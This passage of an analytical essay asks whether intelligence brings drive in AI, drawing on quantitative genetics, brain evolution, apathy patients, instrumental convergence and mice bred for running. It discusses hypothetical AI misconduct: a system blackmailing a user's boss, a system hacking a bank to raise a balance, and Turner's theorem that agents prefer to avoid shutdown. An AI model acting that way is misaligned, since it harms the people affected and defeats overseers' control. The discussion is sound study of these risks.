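Biologists generally expect little variation in traits that matter for survival, because selection removes the worse variants of a gene. The longer and more strongly it acts on a trait, the less genetic variation should be left. The low heritability of traits such as fertility seemed to confirm this. But in 1992 the biologist David Houle compared heritability with another measure, genetic variance relative to the trait's average. The two measures often rank traits differently by their potential to evolve, as Hansen, Pélabon and Houle (2011) explain. *Levels of additive genetic variation vary substantially between species* (2026) gives one reason.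 Heritability is genetic variance divided by total variance, which includes both the genetic variance and the variance from everything else that makes individuals differ. A trait can therefore have a lot of genetic variation but low heritability if food, weather and luck affect it even more.

Strong selection on drive in the past would not guarantee that people today have almost the same amount of it. Traits closely tied to survival and reproduction typically have more genetic variation, on Houle's measure, than body shape does, according to the review *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (2010). *Low interspecific variation and no phylogenetic signal in additive genetic variance* (2023) reports that Bonnet and colleagues found substantial genetic variance in fitness itself, meaning success in leaving offspring, across 19 wild populations of birds and mammals. Biologists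 do not fully understand why selection leaves so much variation.

Penke, Denissen and Miller (2007), in *Evolution, genes, and inter-disciplinary personality research*, argue that people differ in personality because the best personality depends on circumstances. A bold and ambitious person may do well where there are opportunities and badly where there are dangers, so selection never fixes a single level of boldness. They attribute differences in intelligence to a steady supply of slightly harmful mutations that selection is too slow to clear. Several commentators doubted the model, and Penke and colleagues concede that the available theories and data have shortcomings. If they are right, though, intelligence and drive might be nearly unrelated among people because different processes keep each of them varying, and a narrow range of drive would not be needed to explain it.

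None of this research compares people with other kinds of mind, but we can roughly estimate what the objection requires. Biologists often express the spread of a trait as a percentage of its average. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* (2012) puts this at around 10% for the growth rate of young animals, lower for adult size and higher for reproductive rate. Suppose that human drive also has a spread of 10%, and that other minds range from no drive at all up to the human average. Their spread would be largest if half of them had no drive and the other half were as driven as the average person, and it would then be 50% of the human average. So *u* would be at least .2, and at .2 a wide correlation of .6 would still appear among humans as about .15.

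For *u* to be as low as .027, either the spread of human drive would have to be only 1.3% of its average, about a third of the figure for the height of adult men, or some minds would have to be far more driven than people. Pélabon, Hilde and colleagues (2020) warn in *On the use of the coefficient of variation* that comparing such percentages between traits may be inappropriate, and the comparison is especially difficult for drive because nobody has a scale for it with a true zero. But the calculation does cast doubt on the common picture in which people are all near the top of the range of drive and other minds are spread out below them. In that picture, the narrow range of human drive probably cannot hide a strong link by itself.

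### What the formula assumes

The calculation so far assumes that people are special only in their drive. *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* (Gross and Fleischman, 1983) sets out the conditions under which the formula is exact. The relation between the two traits must be a straight line with equal scatter along it, and selection must depend on only one of them, which here is drive.

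Suppose humans were selected from the wide population on drive alone, and drive and intelligence have a correlation of .6 in that population. People could then have almost identical drives and still differ in intelligence 80% as much as the wide population does, since the square root of 1 − .36 is .8. That can't be right if the wide population includes mice and future AI systems. People are presumably close together in intelligence as well.

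A narrow range in both traits hides more. In the data on college admission tests, requiring an ACT score above 29 in addition to the SAT score of 1200 lowers the correlation from .43 to .25. *Direct Selection* includes a formula for this case too, which is equivalent to

*r*′ / (1 − *r*′²) = *u*<sub>drive</sub> × *u*<sub>intelligence</sub> × *r* / (1 − *r*²)

Only the product of the two ratios matters. To reduce a correlation of .6 to .02, the product must be about .021, which would happen if people's spread in each trait were about a seventh of the wider spread. To reduce it to .04, the spread in each would have to be about a fifth. These fractions are much easier to believe than a thirty-seventh of the spread in drive alone, so the objection is more plausible if it treats people as alike in both intelligence and drive.

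But the formula for two traits holds only if selection acts on each separately. Selection on a combination of traits can create a correlation between traits that were unrelated. In an example from *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, 1,000 applicants have two unrelated scores and an employer takes the 20% with the highest total. Among the successful applicants, the scores correlate at -.71, because anybody who did badly on one must have done very well on the other. Something similar may have happened in evolution if our ancestors could make up for a lack of cleverness with persistence, or the other way round. In that case the human correlation would be lower than the formula predicts and might have the opposite sign, as with the misleading test for pilots.

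It is also doubtful that drive rises with intelligence in a straight line. Intelligence might increase drive only up to some level, perhaps because a mind that already pursues its goals all day can hardly pursue them harder. If nearly all people are above that level, the correlation among them would be near zero. The human correlation would then be a fair guide to AI systems that are already as driven as people, but a poor guide to systems that start with very little drive.

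Researchers disagree about how much such violations matter. Gross and Fleischman tested the correction on scores from 913 schoolchildren, using data in which the relation was uneven and selection depended on more than one score. When selection kept 90% of the children, the corrected correlation was off by at most 14%. When it kept 70%, the error was as large as 37%, and in one of the six data sets the correction usually made the correlation less accurate. Carretta and Ree, who are more optimistic, cite an analysis of enlistment test scores from 147,288 people in the US Navy. Every corrected correlation in it was more accurate than the uncorrected one, even when selection kept only the top tenth. But if scores follow the bell curve, the top tenth still has about 40% of the original spread. The objection is about a much narrower range, where small departures from the assumptions could matter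 a lot.

Correcting for range restriction also requires choosing the right wide population. Carretta and Ree describe a law school that wants to know how well an admission test predicts its students' grades. The school makes the correction using the spread of scores across the whole country, but it should have used the spread among its own applicants, because it selects its students from them. For AI, the corresponding population would be the systems that developers have built or might soon build.

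People who make the objection often compare humans with all possible minds instead. But that collection has no average drive and no spread until somebody decides how to count its members, including whether a chess program counts once or once for each of its slightly different versions. The spread of drive may be tiny if most of the minds are chess programs, thermostats and the like, or enormous if we include enough fanatics. The ratio *u* could be almost anything, so the claim that people vary little compared with all possible minds has no definite meaning.

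Even with a well-chosen population of AI systems, the formula alone would not justify applying the human result to them. The formula corrects for a narrow range within one population. It works for the law school because the students are a subset of the applicants, but people are not a subset of AI systems. Applying a result to a different population requires a shared mechanism, as the theory of transportability shows.

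Personnel psychologists have had difficulty correcting for differences between two groups even when both are well defined. They often study how well a test predicts performance among people a company has already hired, then estimate how well it would do so among all applicants. According to Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, earlier analyses had systematically overcorrected, and the true relationships are considerably weaker than psychologists had thought. Anyone who corrects for the difference between people and other minds has much less information to use.

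### Hiding a link or cutting it

In a town where homes with more powerful heaters have warmer living rooms, a letting agency might list only homes whose living rooms are between 20 and 21 degrees. Among the listed homes, heater power and temperature would be almost unrelated. The agency's selection would hide the link without changing anything in the homes, so a tenant who installed a more powerful heater would still get a warmer room.

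Now suppose the town council fits every home with a thermostat set to 20.5 degrees. Temperatures again vary very little and are almost uncorrelated with heater power. But this time a bigger heater does not make the room warmer, because the thermostat turns it off sooner.

The letting agency's selection of homes is range restriction, and the formula covers only that case. Carretta and Ree note that direct selection on a trait lowers its correlation with another trait without changing the slope of the line that predicts the other trait from it. If each extra degree goes with an extra 200 watts of heating in the town as a whole, it does so among the listed homes too. If every home had a thermostat, we could infer nothing about the heater from an extra degree. We could therefore distinguish the two cases with an accurate thermometer, even though the correlations look alike. We can't make the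 same check for drive, because no scale exists on which a person, a dog and a language model could all have comparable scores.

Natural selection could have hidden a link between intelligence and drive by removing individuals whose drive was too weak and leaving everything else alone. Or it could have cut the link by building bodies that produce hunger and fear at a roughly fixed strength, regardless of intelligence. The shared machinery that Tooby and Cosmides describe seems closer to the second. Hunger, for instance, depends largely on how long ago a person ate, and being better at reasoning does not make someone hungrier. So the main argument for low variation in drive is also a reason to doubt that the formula applies to it.

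The answer may differ between drives. Evolution could plausibly have fixed the strength of hunger separately, but it is much harder to see how it could have done so for a person's determination to finish a book or start a company. Such projects depend on what a person can imagine and plan, so intelligence may still affect how strongly people pursue them. Traits such as persistence and achievement striving are closer to this kind of motivation than to hunger, and people visibly differ in them, so the objection is weaker for these traits and the near-zero correlations deserve more weight.

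If evolution did remove the link between intelligence and drive in humans, we cannot learn from human data whether the two are linked in a mind whose drives evolution did not set. Similarly, we cannot learn from homes with thermostats whether a bigger heater would make a home without one warmer. It might, or the heaters might not be connected at all. No correction formula can help, because the data do not contain this information.

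### Less reassurance, but no evidence of a link

A near-zero correlation between intelligence and drive among humans is weaker evidence against a link in AI than it first appears, whether evolution hid the link in humans or removed it. This weakens the reassuring argument but does not show that the alarming argument is right.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose somebody starts out 50% confident that greater intelligence brings greater drive in AI systems. If people varied widely in drive and worked in the same way as AI systems, a near-zero correlation in humans might have a 10% chance of appearing if there were a link in AI and a 90% chance if there were none. Learning of the near-zero correlation should then lower this person's confidence in a link from 50% to 10%. Now suppose the objection is largely correct, so that the human correlation had a 70% chance of being near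 zero even with a link in AI, and still a 90% chance without one. Confidence should then fall only to about 44%. If the objection is entirely correct, the human result was equally likely with or without a link, and confidence should stay at 50%. It should not rise above that, because showing that evidence against a link is weak does not provide evidence for one.

The human data also provide some evidence if evolution did not remove the link between intelligence and drive. Suppose that people cover a fifth of the wider spread in both traits. By the formula for two traits, a correlation of .9 across the wider spread would produce a correlation of about .18 among people. Psychologists would have noticed that in samples of tens of thousands of people, so a nearly perfect link is hard to reconcile with their results.

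Treating a corrected correlation as an estimate of the real link would be a mistake. Suppose the correlation between intelligence and drive were .6 across a wide range of drive, and a narrow range reduced it to the .04 that Stanek and Ones found for persistence. The same narrowing would imply a wide-range correlation of only .18 from their .01 for conscientiousness, and -.75 from the -.06 that Clearer Thinking found for industriousness. With a correction this large, a small difference between two samples or questionnaires is enough to change whether intelligence seems to strengthen drive or suppress it.

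## Drives that evolved before intelligence

Animals sought food and avoided danger for hundreds of millions of years before any of them was intelligent, so intelligent animals may have inherited their drives from ancestors that weren't. This possibility weakens the alarming argument that intelligent machines will want things because every intelligent animal does.

### From bacteria to cortex

Even bacteria, which have no nerve cells, do something like pursuing a goal. When a swimming bacterium senses that food is getting scarcer or poison more concentrated, it changes direction until conditions improve, as Heylighen (2026) describes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*.

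Nerve cells appeared about 750 to 800 million years ago, and Cisek (2019), in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, reconstructs how early animals used them. At first, a shortage of nutrients set off random movement. Because food is unevenly spread, this tended to bring the animal to a richer spot, where the shortage ended and the movement stopped. Animals soon had two responses to hunger. They stayed and filtered food from the water if there was any, and swam off if there was none. Cisek concedes that this scenario is hypothetical, but some of the chemistry behind it still works in very different animals. In roundworms, flatworms, molluscs and vertebrates, for example, dopamine governs the switch between searching nearby and moving on.

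The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet it weighs what it wants against what it dislikes. Bennett (2021), in *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, reviews experiments in which the worm had to cross a copper barrier, which repels it, to reach food. Whether it crossed depended on how strong the food smell was relative to the copper concentration. The worm's response to carbon dioxide, which can be a sign of food or of a predator, depends on hunger. It approaches the gas when hungry and avoids it when well fed.

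Bennett argues that this kind of steering by nerves and muscles emerged about 600 million years ago in early bilaterians, the group that includes worms, insects and vertebrates. It is common throughout the group, and it would have helped the first members find food on the sea floor. The closest relatives of bilaterians mostly lack it. Sea anemones, for example, wait for food to come to them. If researchers keep disturbing an anemone, it may not crawl away until hours later, and it doesn't reliably move in the opposite direction.

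The ancestor of all vertebrates was a worm-like swimmer whose nervous system, according to Cisek, consisted mainly of a rudimentary hypothalamus attached to circuits for swimming. The hypothalamus still regulates hunger and sleep in people. This animal could also flee from a shadow. Lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors split from ours about 520 million years ago, have separate circuits for approach and escape. Researchers can make a lamprey flee or turn towards something by electrically stimulating different parts of its midbrain. Small objects excite the approach cells, while large looming ones excite the escape cells. Rodents have two such circuits in the corresponding region, and macaques cower and flee when researchers activate that region with chemicals. Lampreys also have all the circuitry studied so far in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions.

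The cortex expanded greatly only much later, in mammals. It grew from a part of the brain that had guided foraging, mostly by smell. The telencephalon consists mostly of the cortex and the structures that work closely with it. In *Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives its share of the brain as 22% in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 51% in chickens, 77% in certain parrots, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. Byrnes infers that flexible, recognisably intelligent behaviour requires a huge increase in this part of the brain. Frogs have hunger and fear, so those drives do not require the increase.

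### Where the neat sequence is disputed

Mammals got their neocortex by enlarging and reorganising a region that the earliest vertebrates already had half a billion years ago. The idea of a "triune brain", which the neuroscientist Paul MacLean and the astronomer Carl Sagan developed and popularised in the 1960s and 1970s, is therefore wrong. It holds that evolution added an emotional brain to a reptilian one and then added the rational neocortex, but the earliest vertebrates had precursors of all three.

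Learning may also be as old as wanting. Bennett argues that associative learning, such as learning that a smell predicts food, began in the same early bilaterians as steering towards food. Byrnes suspects that the human cortex and the mushroom body, a learning centre in the brains of fruit flies, descend from one ancestral structure, though he is less sure what that ancestor could do. It is also unclear whether steering began with bilaterians, because hydras, which are relatives of the anemones, move directly towards light, and a few jellyfish swim away from danger.

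Cisek doubts that evolution ever added a separate thinking system. In his account, object recognition, choosing between actions, and perhaps abstract thought are refinements of control loops that began with feeding. Heylighen holds that knowledge and values evolved together, because an animal's senses mainly detect what matters to its survival. If they are right, it is misleading to think of intelligence as a separate part added to an older system.

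The objection to the alarming argument holds even if scientists disagree about how separate drive and intelligence are in the brain and when each began to grow. It depends only on the fact that nobody has found a lineage that became intelligent first and acquired drives afterwards.

### Why clever animals are weak evidence

We would expect every intelligent animal to have drives whether or not intelligence produces them. Even if intelligence has no effect on drives, these animals would have inherited them from their ancestors, because natural selection would have removed any descendant that stopped caring about food. So the fact that all intelligent animals have drives isn't evidence for either hypothesis, just as the fact that they all have guts isn't evidence that intelligence produces guts.

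Finding more animals that became intelligent independently would not rescue the argument, however many there were, if they all inherited drive from the same ancestor. Bennett reports strong evidence that episodic memory, the ability to remember particular events, evolved separately in mammals, birds and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses. But on Bennett's account, the last common ancestor of octopuses and people, an early bilaterian, already steered towards food and away from danger, so drive did not evolve separately in each group.

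Drives evolved before intelligence, which shows that drive can exist without much intelligence. We can't infer from this whether the reverse is possible, since evolution never produced intelligence without drive.

A third possibility is that animals needed drives to become intelligent. Brains use a lot of energy, and better predictions justify that energy use only if the animal acts on them. An anemone that waits for food to drift past would gain little from a mental map of the sea floor. If so, intelligence and drive would go together in animals because drive made intelligence worth having. That reason would not apply to a machine whose developers pay for the electricity and choose what it learns.

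### People and mice that stop wanting

Some brain injuries come close to separating drive from intelligence. People with auto-activation deficit no longer start things on their own. They may do nothing for hours without feeling bored, yet act fairly normally when somebody asks them to. The causes include carbon monoxide poisoning, lack of oxygen and, in at least one case, a wasp sting.

In 1989 Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. Their main symptoms were inertia and loss of drive, while their intellectual function was intact. Brain scans showed damage to the lentiform nuclei, especially the pallidum, a part of the basal ganglia that carries much of their output. The patients had few or none of the movement problems that often follow such damage, so paralysis or stiffness does not explain their inactivity.

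In *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, Levy and Dubois class auto-activation deficit as the most severe form of apathy, distinct from the form in which people have trouble working out a plan. Someone with auto-activation deficit cannot start thoughts or actions on their own, but still responds relatively well to outside demands.

*Disconnecting force from money* (2008) tested this contrast with a hand grip. In one task, the experimenters told people how hard to squeeze. In the other, the amount of money people could win depended on how hard they squeezed. The researchers suspected that the patients had lost the step that turns an expected reward into effort. As the title suggests, the damage weakened the connection between money and force, although the patients could still squeeze harder when told to. They presumably understood that a stronger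 squeeze would earn them more.

These cases are not clear-cut. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (2019) reports that the syndrome often comes with problems in planning and mental control, though some patients have no cognitive impairment. Laplane and colleagues scanned seven of their patients with positron emission tomography, which measures how much energy brain tissue uses, and found reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex. So the injury was in an old part of the brain, but it also affected a part that expanded late in evolution. Some patients also performed compulsive activities, occasionally very elaborate, so they had not lost all self-started behaviour.

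Damage to the basal ganglia doesn't usually have this effect either. A review, *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, found abulia, a marked loss of initiative, in 28% of people with damage to the caudate nucleus and 10% of those with damage to the lentiform nuclei. The patients with auto-activation deficit are therefore a small and unusual group. But a few clear cases are enough to show that an adult can lose most of their drive and keep most of their intelligence. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) proposes that one part of the basal ganglia serves motivation in humans, as researchers had long suspected it did in other animals.

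Experiments on mice support the same conclusion. In the 1990s, Richard Palmiter's laboratory at the University of Washington engineered mice whose dopamine neurons could not make dopamine. The mice seemed normal at birth, but within a few weeks they hardly moved. They starved even with food in reach unless they received L-dopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine.

The laboratory later tested whether these dopamine-deficient mice could still learn where to find food in a T-shaped maze. The mice were too inactive to test, so some received caffeine, which got them moving without restoring dopamine. They did not reliably go to the food during training. But they went to the correct arm once L-dopa had restored their dopamine, so they must have learned where the food was while they lacked the motivation to seek it. This adds to the human cases because the mice acquired the knowledge,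 rather than only retaining it, while their dopamine was missing.

However, finding food in a maze takes far less than general intelligence, and the mice had lived on L-dopa between experiments. The patients had learned to talk, read and reason as children with normal drives, who were curious, hungry and keen on praise, and they lost their drive only afterwards. So the cases show that intelligence can survive the loss of drive, at least for a while, but not whether a mind could become intelligent without ever having had drives.

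The patients also show that drive has separable parts. They need someone else to start them and often to keep prompting them. A language model also needs someone to start it, but an AI agent may then work on a task for hours without further input from the user. The abilities to start and to keep going seem to fail together in people, but a machine that never starts anything by itself could still be very persistent.

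### Drives from self-maintenance

Heylighen, a systems theorist, argues from evolutionary history that language models have no drives of their own. A living thing must constantly rebuild itself by taking in food and energy, getting rid of waste and repairing damage, or it dies. Natural selection therefore favoured organisms with a drive to keep this process going. Evolution also gave them what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, which are internal stand-ins for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, can make an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison kills it. Pain, fear and curiosity work in a similar way, and Heylighen regards human values as the latest additions to this system.

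A language model doesn't rebuild itself. If the power fails, it stops and does nothing to restore the power, because the data centre's staff do that. Its purpose is to produce something for somebody else, and its goals come from its users. Heylighen concludes that it has acquired preferences but no inherent values, and that it has no reason to compete for resources or dominate anybody. In his view, AI systems are submissive because developers and users select them for usefulness. He worries less about domination than about chatbots that flatter people with delusions.

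In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry says he thinks people use the word "goal" for two different things, the stable drives of evolved creatures and the narrow targets of programmed systems. If nobody asks a language model anything, he writes, it will "just sit there impassively until the end of time." One reader replied that this was true of chatbots, but that AI agents can now pursue goals for longer and longer periods.

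Heylighen's argument that animal drives came from self-maintenance is convincing. But Heylighen also infers that there are no drives without self-maintenance, as LeCun and Zador did in a simpler form. Justifying that inference requires showing that nothing else can make a system pursue goals persistently.

The medical evidence also suggests that the need to maintain oneself is not enough to produce drive. Patients with auto-activation deficit still have bodies to maintain, and a mouse without dopamine needs food as much as any other mouse. Their bodies go on rebuilding themselves, but the behaviour that should serve this process is missing. A particular brain mechanism produces that behaviour, and it evolved because bodies need things. A process other than evolution might produce a mechanism with similar effects for a different reason.

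Heylighen himself gives an example of behaviour that does not depend on self-maintenance. A user who is about to be fired asks an AI system for help, and the system finds compromising information to blackmail the user's boss with. Heylighen believes developers can prevent this with safeguards. But the system in his example pursues its user's goal further than it should, even though it has no survival instinct or wish to dominate. By his definition it has no drive, because the goal is not its own, but it may still pursue that goal very persistently.

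### A learning system and a steering system

Byrnes starts from much the same biology but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and cerebellum, takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. It starts without useful knowledge and learns from experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes largely specify it in advance. It sends reward and other signals to the learning subsystem. For example, it may reward a squirrel for burying nuts and a person for gaining status, so similar learning systems end up doing very different things.

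The steering subsystem can also act by itself. A dark shape expanding in a mouse's upper field of view is often a bird of prey, and a brainstem circuit makes the mouse run in response. Byrnes argues that the genes could not have wired this response to the visual cortex, because which cells there will come to represent birds is not fixed in advance. He therefore thinks the brain needs two sets of visual circuits, one for fixed reactions and another for learning.

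According to Byrnes, every human motivation, including the wish to understand the universe, ultimately comes from the steering subsystem, while the learning subsystem contributes the concepts and plans. This would explain why intelligence and drive can vary separately, since a bigger cortex makes an animal better at getting what it wants but does not by itself give it anything to want. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a neuroscientist who had independently proposed that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain calls Byrnes's account a "remarkable synthesis". Cisek's work fits the account less well, because he sees the cortex as an outgrowth of the same control system and doubts that the brain divides so cleanly.

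The computer scientist and neuroscience writer Jeff Hawkins accepts a similar division and concludes that machines modelled on the cortex alone would be safe. He compares a cortex without the older parts of the brain to a map, which has no goals. Byrnes objects that a machine has to do things to be useful, so its developers will attach some kind of steering system, and the machine's safety will depend on that system.

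He expects developers to include whatever a machine needs to become intelligent, which probably means a drive like curiosity, at least early in training. They will then add the goal they want it to achieve. For example, somebody who wants an AI system to make money might reward it for increasing a bank balance. That would work until the system became clever enough to increase the balance by hacking the bank. The system would lack the social instincts that make most people considerate, because nobody yet knows how to build them.

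Byrnes mainly describes future machines that learn as brains do, and he does not expect language models to develop into general intelligence. But his reply to Hawkins applies to any kind of AI. Even if intelligence never produces drive, the people who build intelligent machines have reasons to give them drive.

### Reasons to persist

Instrumental convergence gives a system with a goal reasons to persist, regardless of where the goal came from. The coffee robot was one example. Byrnes gives another in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. An agent that plans ahead and wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep wanting this until it succeeds, because a cure would become less likely if it stopped caring. He argues in *Two subsystems* that even curiosity can arise this way, since a capable system that wants to invent a better solar cell will learn that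 seeking new information helps.

This is the main reply to Heylighen, as it was to LeCun and Zador. It doesn't explain where the first goal comes from, but for a language model, a user's request might supply it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks people infer too much from this reasoning. He distinguishes the claim that certain things, such as money or power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will actually pursue them. For example, Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For AI to be a catastrophic danger, agents would have to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than either.

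Alex Turner and colleagues had tried to put the argument on a mathematical footing in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states, each of which has a reward, and rewards count for less the further away they are. The power of a state *s* is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

A reward's weight is multiplied by γ, which is between 0 and 1, for each step into the future. *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because power concerns only the future. The average is over the different rewards that the states might have. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

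Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, having more options means having at least as much power. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down or enter a room with two places where it can stay. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. Shutting down gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent prefers to stay on in the other four. If the room had a hundred places, the agent would prefer to stay on in 100 of every 101 cases.

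Thorstad objects that counting cases in this way is poor evidence about any real agent. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but this does not make a decent person likely to harm her. Training doesn't assign values at random. He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland had enough states, the same theorem would imply that most agents prefer to go there. So either designers have an easy way to make AI harmless, or the number of options is a poor guide to what agents will do.

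That seems a fair criticism of the theorem as a forecast, but it matters more for power-seeking than for drive. Thorstad is criticizing claims about resistance to shutdown and the disempowerment of humanity, and drive requires much less than either. An agent with strong scruples could pursue its goals as persistently as one with none. Thorstad would not rob a bank, for example, but he presumably goes to work regularly to earn money.

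To support his view that language models are unlikely to pursue goals at all costs, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows the model understood the problem with the plan, but a model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it would do many steps into a real task.

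Auto-activation deficit better illustrates the gap between knowing what would help and pursuing it. If a patient understands that squeezing harder earns more money and still does not squeeze harder, that understanding was not enough to produce the effort. Instrumental reasoning can extend or redirect an existing drive, but something has to turn its conclusions into action. The coffee robot example and Turner's model both omit this step because they assume an agent that always acts on its best plan.

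Heylighen also rejects instrumental convergence on the grounds that a system that tried to work out every possible obstacle to its goal would never finish. Even a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms, far too many for any computer to examine. Heylighen argues that language models avoid this problem by choosing continuations that are plausible in light of human writing, and that people do not write plans that turn humans into paperclips. But a system can discover that money, allies or more time would help without examining every possibility, as people do all the time. People have also written at length about how these things help, so on Heylighen's own account, seeking them is among the most plausible steps that a model could choose.

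### Prediction first, reward later

In animals, the ability to predict the world evolved to serve drives that already existed. Language models develop in the reverse order. They first learn to predict text, and developers then use rewards to change what the models do with that ability. A model fresh from pretraining is therefore the closest thing we have to a system with considerable intelligence and no evolved needs, which evolution never produced.

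A language model is an imperfect test of whether intelligence produces drive, because it learned from the writing of people who had drives and may have picked up some of their habits. If it behaves in a driven way, it could be imitating them, and the behavior need not come from its intelligence.

The order in which intelligence and drive develop also reveals little about the finished system. If Byrnes is right that a learning system gets its direction from reward, an AI's drive depends on whether developers connect its learning system to reward and which behaviour they reward. Pretraining alone might produce a system with little or no drive, and later training could still give it a strong one.

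Whether drives or intelligence come first could affect what a system comes to want. An animal's genes can't tie rewards to concepts it hasn't learned yet, so they make crude signals such as sweetness rewarding, and the animal learns what those signals are good for. A language model already has concepts such as passing a test or pleasing a user when it receives its first reward, so training might attach goals to these concepts directly. This is speculative, and it could be good or bad, depending on which concept the reward happens to strengthen.

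The loops that Cisek describes also switch off, because the behavior they produce removes what triggered it. A hungry animal eats until it is no longer hungry. Natural selection would favor such limits, since an animal that never stopped eating would neglect everything else. A system that developers reward for increasing a bank balance would have no similar stopping point unless they built one in.

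## Animals bred for performance

Selective breeding is the form of evolution most like AI training, because both use a score. Breeders measure a cow's milk yield or a greyhound's racing times and breed from the animals that do best, much as a developer might reward a system for increasing a bank balance. Selective breeding is also easier to interpret than natural selection, because we know what the score was and can compare the animals with unselected relatives.

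An animal can score well because of its ability, its drive, or both. If breeding for performance usually raises both, that is some reason to expect training AI for performance to do the same, even if more able individuals are no more driven than others.

### The High Runner mice

In 1993 researchers in Wisconsin bought 112 male and 112 female mice from a genetically varied laboratory strain and began to breed them for running. The mice mated at random for two generations, and the researchers then divided their descendants into eight separate lines of ten breeding pairs each. They picked four lines at random to become "High Runner" lines and kept the other four as controls (Hillis, Yadgary and colleagues, 2024, *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice*).

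At six to eight weeks of age, each mouse spends six days alone in a cage connected to a running wheel, and a sensor counts the revolutions. Its score is the total for days 5 and 6, because mice may be wary of an unfamiliar wheel at first. In the High Runner lines, the researchers choose the highest-scoring male and female from each family and pair them with mice from other families. Roughly the top 20% of each litter breeds, according to Whitehead, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice*. In the control lines, the researchers choose one male and one female from each family without regard to running. The experiment has run for more than 100 generations.

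These mice run voluntarily and get no food for it. *A red nucleus–VTA glutamate pathway underlies exercise reward* reports that rodents will work for access to a wheel and run more after a period without one. Wheel running is therefore a reasonable measure of one particular drive, although a high score also requires a strong heart and muscles.

After about 22 generations, three of the four High Runner lines were turning their wheels 2.5 to 3 times as often as the controls, and the fourth caught up a few generations later. Then the lines stopped improving, even though the researchers kept selecting the best runners.

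The mice became physically more capable. When made to run on a treadmill, High Runner mice have more endurance than controls and can take up more oxygen. They also have larger hearts and different muscles, and *Early‐life exercise effects on Achilles tendon in mice* reports that their tendons seem to be relatively stronger.

The motivation of High Runner mice seems to have changed as well. Hillis and colleagues list differences in dopamine, serotonin and the endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals, and associate them all with motivation to run. The mice are also more active than controls in cages without a wheel. *Regulation of Voluntary Physical Activity Behavior* (Ruiz-Tejada, Neisewander and Katsanos, 2022) reviews further evidence from drugs. Drugs that act on one type of dopamine receptor, D1, make very active mice run less but have no effect on inactive ones. This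 evidence is hard to interpret because drugs that stimulate the receptor and drugs that block it both reduce running. The stimulating drugs may make the mice groom themselves instead.

Capacity and motivation are hard to separate completely. Blocking dopamine receptors also reduces forced running, so a treadmill test measures more than the heart and muscles. But it would be difficult to explain larger hearts by motivation alone, or changes in the brain's reward system by capacity alone. Selection on a performance score probably raised both capacity and motivation.

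It is less clear that the mice became more driven in general. Whitehead and colleagues kept 100 pairs from generation 97 together for life, without wheels, and counted the young they raised. The High Runner pairs did not raise significantly more or fewer young than the controls, and they did not die sooner. So the stronger drive to run did not obviously reduce reproduction, at least in cages with plenty of food. But these results don't suggest that High Runner mice pursue every goal harder. They eat more than controls, but they also use more energy.

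The number of revolutions a High Runner line runs each day doesn't reveal what selection has changed in it, because different combinations of traits can produce the same score. All four High Runner lines increased their daily revolutions by about the same amount, but some run faster and others run for longer. The genes behind the running also kept changing after the running levelled off. Hillis and colleagues found 258 regions of the genome that differed between High Runner and control lines at generation 22. A comparable analysis of generation 61 found 11, and the clearest differences in the two generations hardly overlapped. In their simulations, chance changes and sampling error could not account for this.

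### How selection changes a trait that nobody scored

Breeders often change traits that they did not select for. In *Avoidance learning and failure to learn in two strains of rats*, Joffe trained rats from two lines bred to differ in emotional reactivity. The rats had 14 days to learn an escape response in a box with two compartments. The more reactive rats avoided the unpleasant event less often, and far more of them never learned to avoid it. Breeding for emotional reactivity had apparently changed the rats' learning scores, although fear may have kept some rats from using what they had learned.

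Geneticists call such a change a correlated response to selection, and they predict it with the multivariate breeder's equation:

Δ*z* = *G* *P*<sup>−1</sup> *S*

Here Δ*z* lists the change in each trait's average from one generation to the next, and *S* lists how far the chosen parents' average for each trait is above that of all the candidates. *P* is a table of the traits' variances and covariances (a covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations). *G* is a similar table that contains only the genetic part that parents reliably pass on.

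Multiplying *S* by the inverse of *P* gives β, the strength of selection on each trait by itself. This step is needed because parents chosen for one trait may also be above average in another just because the two are correlated. For ability (A) and drive (D), the equation becomes

change in ability = *G*<sub>AA</sub>β<sub>A</sub> + *G*<sub>AD</sub>β<sub>D</sub>

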